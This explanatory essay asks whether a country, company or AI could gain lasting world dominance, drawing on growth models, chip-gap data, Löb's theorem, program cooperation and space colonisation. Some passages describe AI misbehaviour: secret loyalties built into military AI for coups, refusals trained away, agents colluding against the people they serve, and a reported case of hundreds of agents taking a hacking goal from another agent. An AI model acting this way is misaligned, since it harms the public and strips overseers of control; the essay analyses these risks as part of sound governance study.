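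Hanson did not object to every singleton, and said he might even join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to share Yudkowsky's assumptions. He worried about the war it might take to create one. He compared an AI project with a person who announces a plan to step on an ant and badly underestimates how the ant can respond. If new AIs could not easily take over the world, a project that said it intended to do so could needlessly start a serious conflict.

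Part of the disagreement may have been moral. A reader of *Singletons Rule OK* suggested that Hanson cared more about total welfare and Yudkowsky more about average welfare. If total welfare matters more, a crowded, competitive future could be better than a comfortable one in which a singleton limited the population.

Hanson's warning doesn't depend on who was right about the technology, because governments must act on what they think their rivals believe and can't tell in advance whether a project will gain a decisive lead. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. A state that takes the possibility of a decisive lead seriously has a motive to seize the project, speed it up or sabotage someone else's.

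### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might also dominate without fighting anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses whether economic growth alone could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. The post is openly speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

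Large economies currently grow roughly exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this, because a country could turn its output directly into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with an equation for a country's output at time t, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

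If the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else together has 40 per cent, the equation gives these results:

| Leader's output has multiplied by | Everyone else's has multiplied by | Leader's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 99.8% |

The equation predicts infinite output at a finite date, so no real economy could follow it for long. It can describe growth only until technology reaches its limits. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges.

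Trade makes the leader's task harder. If all the other countries trade freely, they grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to stay ahead of them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter would be 200 per cent. That ratio would go from a third to eight-thirds, giving the United States 73 per cent of the total. A group of countries could pass half more easily, and the United States and its allies already produce more than that.

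No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other foreign suppliers, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to make them. Forethought imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of what it was. A leading country with more than half of the world's output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. It might not need to stop trading, because threatening to stop could get it better terms.

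Copying is the strongest force against the leader. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more thinking time. Forethought believes that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any model they can pay to use.

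Ordinary business would spread the technology too. An American AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Both sides would profit, and the robots could then build more robots in Germany. Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, most of the new industry might be as well. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that would make the country richer. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It considers the most likely version to be a group of allies that extends today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

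A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI does the research. No human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit, and a country with more advanced AI could defend itself better against hackers. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument addresses spying, but selling access to the AI would still let other countries learn from it, and a country that kept its best AI at home would give up much of the income it needs to grow.

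Forethought thinks it less likely that a single company could do the same. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, and the government would have those nine months to notice. Forethought originally expected a doubling to take about a year at that stage, but later thought faster growth more plausible.

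### How closely China follows the United States

All these arguments depend on the size of the lead. The American lead in computing power is large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. It projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

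The gap in chip production is as wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Export controls keep Huawei from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment and memory. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

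The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, estimates that the American lead was three to six months until recently and is now nine months. Chinese companies had kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and training on the output of American models. In November 2026 the American government and laboratories moved to block all three. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud") reports that, by renting chips, Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s this year, about twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site, and that this should reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

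A country with far less hardware has therefore stayed within a year of the leader, largely by using the leader's technology. This is the copying that Hanson and Forethought describe. But most of it happens through channels that a determined government can restrict, which might let a leader get further ahead. If Parekh's estimates are right, the lead has already begun to grow, though comparisons in months are rough and depend on which abilities are measured.

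China has a large advantage in electricity. It is building power stations very quickly, and Yew and Wen think its abundant electricity could help it close the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Electricity can't make up for missing chips in the short run, but it would matter more if progress came to depend on a huge industrial build-out, which Forethought names as one way China might take the lead.

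At today's pace of research, a nine-month lead would not let anyone conquer the world. If AI made research ten times faster, the same lead would be worth seven and a half years of progress at the present rate. Whether a nine-month lead means healthy competition or a decisive advantage depends on how much of the research AI has taken over. Several American companies also compete at the frontier, so a national lead isn't yet a lead for any one of them, unless the government or one company brings the others under control.

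### Taking over a country from the inside

Forethought's copying objection depends on companies competing and voters wanting to be rich. A small group that had seized the government wouldn't face the same limits. Forethought suggests that such a group could have obedient AIs run the state and much of the economy, and could then block any trade that helped other countries catch up. An AI-enabled coup in a leading country could be the first step towards control of the world.

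AI could also make the coup itself easier. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways in which AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopted. Or a few people inside a company could keep its most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons without anyone outside knowing what they had.

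To carry out a coup, a group only has to be ahead of the people who could stop it at home, not foreign rivals, and it starts with whatever army and economy its country already has. A coup is therefore a shorter route to great power than outgrowing the rest of the world, but the group would control only one country and still have to deal with the others.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed this danger in the constitution it published for them in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it uses a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and acts openly.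 The constitution forbids a few things in all circumstances, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

If the training works, a plotter who relied on Claude would face something like the old risk that soldiers won't obey. But someone with access to the model and enough computing power might train the refusal away, and other developers can build models that never had it. The rule therefore protects much better against people who use an AI than against people who make or retrain one.

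### The first to collect the Sun's power

Any lead on Earth might be temporary. Technology must reach its limits eventually, and once the leader stops improving, the others can catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could make its position permanent before then by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country had 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, and it took 90 per cent of the sunlight. It would keep that share even after everyone's technology was equal. It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly all of the sunlight. That would require some advantage to moving first, and other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

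Some people who study the governance of space think there is such an advantage. Their argument concerns Dyson swarms, huge numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power mines on asteroids or planets, which would supply material for more collectors. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for taking Mercury apart this way, the work takes 31 years, but the machines mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four. Even a thousandth of a complete swarm would receive about two million times as much sunlight as the Earth does.

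On one estimate, the first builder's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years of such growth and 150 times after five. If the first builder began with $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A rival who spent only $500 million would stay 80 times smaller for as long as both grew at the same rate, and once all the sunlight was being collected, the first builder would have almost 99 per cent of it. The first builder could also put collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade later ones. No specific law currently forbids any of this.

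Critics doubt that anyone would get four years. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably do so on Earth too, so every power that had them would start expanding at once, knowing that even a year's delay could be fatal. Defenders reply that the strongest powers might be busy competing on Earth while a weaker one devoted all its resources to space. That is possible, but the stronger powers would have to overlook a prize that critics and defenders agree is decisive.

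Others think the contest would be decided before it reached space. The economy could grow so much on Earth alone that the leader would already dominate, and a swarm would only add to its power. A more intelligent AI on Earth might also defeat a less intelligent one with far more energy.

The most practical objection is that almost none of the necessary technology exists. Self-copying mines and factories would have to survive radiation and send power and data over planetary distances. Developing them quickly would take a research effort bigger than the Apollo programme and impossible to hide. Supporters have suggested that a builder might pose as an asteroid-mining company or work on the far side of the Sun, out of sight of telescopes on Earth. One of them gives such concealment only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then not for long.

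The objections make a surprise victory unlikely, but they don't affect Forethought's more modest point that a power which already dominated the Earth could make its dominance last. Light delay wouldn't prevent this either. A signal crosses the Earth's orbit in 17 minutes, and a swarm that grew 80-fold in four years would grow by less than 0.01% in those 17 minutes.

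## A world power that divides from within

A power that controlled the Earth could exchange messages with any of its parts in a fifth of a second. It might still break up because its parts came to want different things. Wolf Tivy makes this case in the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, which is aimed at people who hope to build an AI that would take over the world and protect human values forever. Such an AI would need to keep its original goals and also remain a single agent. Tivy thinks it could do neither, for four reasons:

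1. A value system that succeeds changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit.
2. A large agent needs specialized parts, which acquire interests of their own.
3. An agent that has beaten every rival has no outside enemy to hold its parts together.
4. Theorems about logic and computation prevent any agent from fully modelling itself.

### When values become obsolete

Tivy's example of an obsolete concept is American liberty, which was clear in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous and in some respects harmful because of its own success. A singleton that had to protect "persons" might face a harder version of this problem once people could copy, merge and edit minds. Human societies cope by letting their values change, sometimes through a revolution, but an AI with orders to preserve its values couldn't do that.

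This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could fix a rich set of values for all time, but a weaker reason to expect a singleton to break up, because a singleton can reinterpret its values and remain a singleton. The United States has reinterpreted liberty many times and fought only one civil war over it. A changing concept divides a power when parts of that power reinterpret the concept in different ways and no authority can settle the dispute. On one planet, the parts can compare interpretations as often as they like. Some rules also depend on fewer concepts than others, so a ban on private nuclear weapons would probably stay clear for longer than a promise of liberty.

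### Do specialized parts become factions?

Armies, intelligence agencies, industries and big cities all have their own politics. Tivy argues that their practical incentives conflict even when they agree on ultimate values. Uncertainty can create factions too. If a world power doesn't know whether its future should rest on heavy industry or on engineered living systems, and argument can't settle the question, it has to build both and compare them. The two will then compete for land and resources. In Tivy's view, even a superintelligent dictator would eventually lose touch with such a system, or take in so much of its conflict that the dictator's own mind lost coherence.

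Human history has many examples of powers that divided from within, but some causes of human faction may not apply to AI. Human officials have careers, friends and salaries that depend on their department, and they can hide what they intend. The owner of an AI can make a thousand copies of it, which no ruler can do with a trusted general. The owner can also test the copies, read their records and close a department without anyone losing a job.

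Some causes of division would remain even if all the agents were copies. If a world government judged its security agents by the number of plots they uncovered, and trained them on the results, they might learn to prefer a world with more plots. Identical agents can also reach different conclusions because they have seen different evidence. One set of copies might run the industrial programme and another the ecological one, each convinced that its own programme served the common goal better. Such a dispute would be less dangerous than a clash of ultimate aims because new evidence could resolve it, but the two groups could still ruin each other's plans.

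The human body shows that specialization doesn't have to produce factions. It has a couple of hundred types of cell, with nearly identical genes, and they usually cooperate for decades. Most of these cells can pass on their genes only by helping the whole body to reproduce. The exception is cancer, when mutated cells multiply at the body's expense. Computers copy programs far more accurately than cells copy DNA, but an AI agent that learns as it works will change after it has been copied, unless it is reset. The danger of factions is greatest where a part can gain at the expense of the whole, and a designer of AI agents has more control over whether that is possible than a ruler of people does.

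### Without an outside enemy

Alliances often collapse after a victory. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies in 1945 and enemies within a few years. Tivy generalizes from such cases to claim that minds and states are united only while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a counterexample. The country was largely at peace for more than two centuries, although it faced almost no foreign threat for most of that time. The shoguns controlled the regional lords by making them live in the capital at regular intervals and leave their families there as hostages. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, and this outside threat helped to bring down the regime in 1868.

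A rebellion can also unite the rest of a world power, as an outside enemy would. If a hundred equal provinces have agreed to put down any rebellion, a province that rebels alone has to fight the other 99. It has a chance only if many of them join it or stand aside, which is why rulers try so hard to prevent conspiracies. The lack of an outside enemy doesn't make collapse certain, though no human state has lasted long enough to show that such an arrangement could be permanent.

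Tivy also sets a higher standard for unity than Bostrom does. The essay concludes that agency can only be "approximately unified", but Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many agents with their own goals. A government whose ministries disagree is likewise still a government if no ministry can overthrow it or leave.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The mathematical part of the argument appeals to four results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements unprovable. Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own concept of truth. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Martin Löb's result bears most directly on whether an agent can trust itself. Tivy infers from these results that no consistent system can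 fully model its own consequences, and suggests that stable rational agency fails for the same reason.

Löb's theorem concerns systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any arithmetical statement φ, □φ is the claim that φ has a proof in the system. Löb showed in 1955 that if the system can prove □φ → φ, meaning "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore establish its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

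The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can then prove that ψ has a proof, and combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ.
2. The system can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof".
3. If the system also proves □φ → φ, it can conclude "if ψ has a proof, then φ".
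4. That conclusion is ψ. So ψ has a proof, and by the first step φ has one too.

When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff sought a design for a self-rewriting AI that "tiles", meaning that each version approves a successor with the same goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing their paper, Yudkowsky explains that ordinary testing might not be enough, because a small risk of disaster at every rewrite adds up. If each rewrite had a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the goals, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. A mathematical proof carries no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

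An AI that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe might want to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. To approve the successor in advance, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This is □φ → φ again, and by Löb's theorem the AI can prove it only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. But the point of a successor is to find actions that the first AI hasn't thought of. The AI can't approve even an exact copy of itself this way.

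It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor prove theorems but take no actions, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In the model studied in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, an agent given a careless fix may put off an important task forever, because it can always justify leaving the task to a later version of itself.

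This obstacle is much narrower than the one Tivy needs, because it is only that one kind of agent can't prove that its successor is safe. An AI and its exact copy start with the same goals whether or not either can prove anything about the other. The obstacle might stop a cautious AI from building successors, but it gives an AI's existing parts no reason to quarrel.

It also depends on how the agent reasons. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around it, though Yudkowsky described their model as very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which nobody could build but anyone who understands chess could describe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two alternatives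 that avoid the problem.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tivy considers whether AI agents might avoid splitting into factions if any two could settle their disputes by reading each other's source code and each proving that the other would cooperate. Tivy dismisses the idea, arguing that every attempt to construct such a scheme runs into the theorems of Gödel, Löb and others. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already presented a scheme that works because of Löb's theorem.

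In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, the players are programs that play once, and each reads the other's code before choosing.

The simplest solution is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but two CliqueBots will defect if their wording differs even trivially. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble a war between cliques. They studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

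Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, because each must first find a proof that the other cooperates. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. A proof of A would make the second cooperate, and a proof of B would make the first cooperate, so if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "A and B". Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate.

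FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, though it could gain more by defecting. PrudentBot, a stricter program, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded version of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
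|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use axioms that partly contradict each other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved that FairBots still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that how high the limit must be in practice is an open problem, and that researchers have now checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

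These results rebut the claim that logic rules out cooperation between parts of a divided agent. They are hard to apply to real AI systems because each program must know that the code it reads is the code the other is running. Today's AI systems are also neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Levine notes that even the engineers who design them often can't follow their thinking, except by reading the text the systems produce while they reason.

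Transparency could help rebels too. Levine warns that agents able to read each other might collude against the people they work for, in ways people could neither match nor detect. The parts of a singleton might collude against its centre in the same way. A human conspirator has to risk trusting the others, but a program might be able to prove that they would join in.

### Trust without proof

Most agents trust their own reasoning to some degree without ever proving it sound. Probabilities can express this trust in cases where Löb's theorem rules out proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price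 of 70 cents therefore means a probability of 70 per cent. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Many kinds of good reasoning follow from that one condition. The algorithm comes to assign a low probability to finding a proof of a contradiction in its own axioms within any length it can calculate, although it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent in general. It learns what its own probabilities are. It can also handle a paradox such as "tomorrow you will give this statement a probability below 80 per cent". A probability below 80 per cent would make the statement true, and any other probability would make it false, so the algorithm's probability settles extremely close to 80 per cent.

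The algorithm also learns to trust its later judgement. Assuming that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it finds the statement unlikely now. This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a system of proofs. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also deals only with beliefs, so a ruler could trust a successor's knowledge completely and still fear its aims.

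In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that certain goal-pursuing agents would never prefer to modify themselves. Their simplest agent chooses a single plan covering every situation it might face. If the results depend only on how the agent behaves, then for any plan that includes rewriting itself, another plan leads to the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent gains nothing by changing itself.

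Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because a real agent can't plan everything at the start. It has to trust its later self to make decisions it can't predict. They have a similar result for an agent that decides one situation at a time, but they must assume that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself, which a critic like Tivy would deny.

No theorem mentioned here shows that a singleton must break up, so the claim that one is impossible rests mostly on the record of human states and organizations. Gödel's and Löb's results apply to every agent that reasons by formal proof, including a faction planning a revolt, so they don't make division more likely than unity. But nobody has proved that a realistic singleton would stay together either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spent years looking for designs with provably stable goals,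 and Tivy is right that it gave up without finding one.

### Plural minds and divided control

Some researchers reject the idea of a single dominant mind because they see intelligence as social. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers at Google, argues that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group rather than a better individual brain. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew, and language let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that held more knowledge than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The researchers expect AI to continue this sequence, with billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents forming something more like a city than a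 giant brain.

They also cite evidence from AI models' written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that lacked this training, on 8,262 problems. Another AI model graded the reasoning. Text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely than text from its counterpart to contain questions that the model then answered, even after adjusting for length. On one chemistry problem, the grader found five distinct perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that repeatedly rechecked assumptions.

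Kim and colleagues then altered a smaller version of the model as it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with conversational surprise, as in "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, small models began to question themselves and change perspective when the researchers rewarded them only for correct answers and proper formatting.

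The experiments suggest that a kind of internal debate helps these models reason, though the explanation may be simpler than a society of minds. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, which would improve accuracy regardless of how many perspectives it had. The grader also makes mistakes. When Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it attributed 82 per cent of the words to the right person with two speakers, but only 69 per cent with four.

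Even if the interpretation is right, reasoning from several perspectives is different from dividing control. The perspectives in a model's reasoning have no resources of their own, and they disappear once the model has given its answer. A dictator can listen to quarrelling advisers and still make every decision. Evans and colleagues imagine future agents that split into copies, give them different tasks and then recombine the results. The copies could interact a great deal while the agent still acted as a single unit.

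Their case for dividing power is mainly a recommendation. They want AI systems in different branches of government to check each other and to check private companies, because no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That may be wise, but it doesn't show that power will stay divided if nobody takes the advice. They also warn that fear of a single giant mind could lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. But a singleton doesn't have to be a single mind, so someone could accept their whole account of intelligence and still worry that one government or company would control the city.

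AI agents already work under common direction. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes workplaces where teams of people set the strategy and the company's model, Claude, carries it out.

Such unity is easier to maintain in some tasks than in others. Mathematics is about as favourable a case as possible, because when many agents work on one formal proof, the goal is precise, a computer can settle any dispute about whether a step is valid, and no agent would gain land or power by abandoning the project. A world government would have to spend centuries settling disputes among agents that controlled armies and factories, and no proof checker could resolve those disputes.

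Agents can also unite behind the wrong goal. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine reports that they adopted this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. For a world power that relied on similar agents, slowly splitting into factions might be less of a danger than all of the agents adopting the same new goal at once. The singleton would then remain intact but under different control.

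## Colonies around other stars

Earth could probably govern Mars at least as firmly as London governed India. Messages arrive within minutes, and a spacecraft takes about seven months, roughly as long as a sailing ship once took to reach Calcutta. Colonies around other stars would be much harder to govern. Even a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need 17 years to reach the nearest star.

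How much this matters depends on the task. People in an emergency need orders within minutes, but it isn't strange for a legislature to spend ten years revising a law. The table shows how long three tasks would take from Earth, assuming ships to other stars travel at a quarter of the speed of light.

| Task | Mars | Proxima Centauri | A star 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for orders | 6 to 44 minutes | 8.5 years | 200 years |
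| Hear of a crime and send a force to punish it | 7 months | 21 years | 500 years |
| Send out a draft law, hear objections and send the final version | 9 to 66 minutes | 13 years | 300 years |

The signal delay between Earth and Mars would prevent control from Earth only for the quickest tasks. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that a settlement can't pause its life support while lawyers on Earth argue, so it needs its own emergency powers. It would also need its own police. The article claims that no single capital could govern across such delays in any ordinary sense, and expects many centres of power joined by trade and common standards, like the merchant cities of the Hanseatic League.

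That conclusion is too strong for Mars. Ships' captains have emergency powers, yet navies still obey governments. The methods of control that The Space Review describes would also suit a single capital. Earth could issue access keys that expire unless it renews them, or refuse to insure ships that break its rules. The G7 countries used insurance and finance in this way to enforce a price cap on Russian oil. As long as Mars needed parts and credit from Earth, Earth could punish it without sending soldiers.

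Punishment would also fail around Proxima Centauri. A colony that has to wait decades for supplies must be able to live without them, so Earth couldn't threaten it by cutting them off. If the colony's economy doubled every two years, it would be more than a thousand times larger by the time a punitive force arrived. Earth could stop sending the results of its research, but that would hurt only while Earth's technology was still ahead. Distance would interfere least with revising the law, since 13 years isn't long for a constitutional change; the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the American constitution took 202 years to ratify. But a law made on Earth would apply at Proxima only if the local officials chose to enforce it, so a central government would depend almost entirely on their loyalty.

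### The monocultural fallacy

Wright and colleagues think that such loyalty could not last. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, they discuss why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Many people explain this by assuming that aliens share some habit, such as destroying themselves or losing interest in space travel. The astronomer Michael Hart objected in 1975 that such a habit would have to hold for every species throughout its history. The inhabitants of one planet may not have wanted to travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently.

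Wright and colleagues call this mistake the monocultural fallacy. They say people commit it when they take an explanation that might fit one culture and apply it to every culture in the galaxy, and also when they treat a whole species as one culture. Before the fifteenth century, for example, Europeans in general had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet small groups managed it twice.

Wright and colleagues argue that distance matters partly because it makes coercion harder. European powers kept control of some colonies only by sending armies overseas at great expense. Wright and colleagues set two limits on how slow messages can be before a shared culture fails: the length of a lifetime and the pace of cultural change. If people live 80 years, no conqueror could extend a shared culture beyond 80 light-years. The second limit may apply at a shorter distance. If a culture changed noticeably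 every 20 years, messages from Earth would always be three changes out of date when they reached a colony 60 light-years away.

The stars also move. Wright and colleagues modelled a species whose ships fly no faster than today's space probes and whose colonies each launch one ship every 10,000 years. In the model, the species still settles the whole galaxy within a billion years, because the stars' drift carries its colonies past new neighbours. Over such periods, the same drift would separate an empire's neighbouring provinces.

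The argument is weakest in its comparison with lifetimes and cultural change, because physics fixes how long a message takes but not how long people live or how quickly their values change. The limit for beings that lived 10,000 years would be 10,000 light-years, and beings whose culture never changed would never reach the second limit. The claim that every widely scattered species must split into many cultures is also a generalization about all aliens, the kind of claim Hart distrusted. The argument does show that distance removes the usual means of keeping people alike, so colonies would stay alike only for some other reason, such as exact copying of values.

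### Hanson's race to the frontier

Colonies with different values might live peacefully side by side, but Robin Hanson argues that if their differences affect how fast they spread, the fastest will take almost every new star. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them.

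Suppose a colony grows for s years and then launches N seeds, which fly a distance x at speed v. If one seed in A survives the trip, each colony founds N/A new ones on average. Leaving aside the time needed to stop, each generation takes s + x/v years, so the family of colonies advances at an average speed of

w = x / (s + x/v).

A colony can raise w by launching earlier, before it has built as many seeds, or by sending faster seeds, which take more resources and face greater risks. Either choice lowers N/A, the average number of seeds from each colony that survive. While N/A is above 1, a branch of the family that gives up some descendants for speed will pull ahead. This continues until N/A equals 1, because a family that tried to go any faster would die out.

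Even if nobody ever fights, a small difference in speed is enough to decide which family of colonies gets the best stars. If colonies grow for 80 years and then send seeds 10 light-years at half the speed of light, they advance at a tenth of the speed of light on average. They cross the Milky Way in a million years, and in that time a family that is 1 per cent slower falls 1,000 light-years behind.

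Over thousands of generations, this would produce a frontier where people have almost nothing to spare. Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonists who devote almost nothing to luxuries, use up their oases and ignore what happens there after their seeds have left. They would put heavy resources into helping their seeds survive the journey. In the 1998 model, which assumes a constant risk per light-year, doubling a seed's toughness raises its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

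In 1998, Hanson expected the regions behind the frontier to be nearly empty, because anyone left behind would hurry to catch up. Ten years later, he thought that a few colonists would probably stay, and that they could fill the region and defend it. Selection for speed would only weakly affect how they lived, so they could live in almost any way. This makes the model much less bleak, since most of the settled volume would eventually lie behind the frontier.

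The model assumes that colonies are free to choose their own strategies, that useful resources are concentrated at oases, and that neighbouring oases gain little by developing together. The later version also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has nearly the same tools. The most important assumption is that colonists vary in ways their descendants inherit. If everyone behaved identically, competition would have nothing to select, and if descendants didn't resemble their ancestors, a fast family would soon lose its advantage. Hanson gives these assumptions together at least a 5 per cent chance of describing at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now, and says he is neither praising that future nor warning against it.

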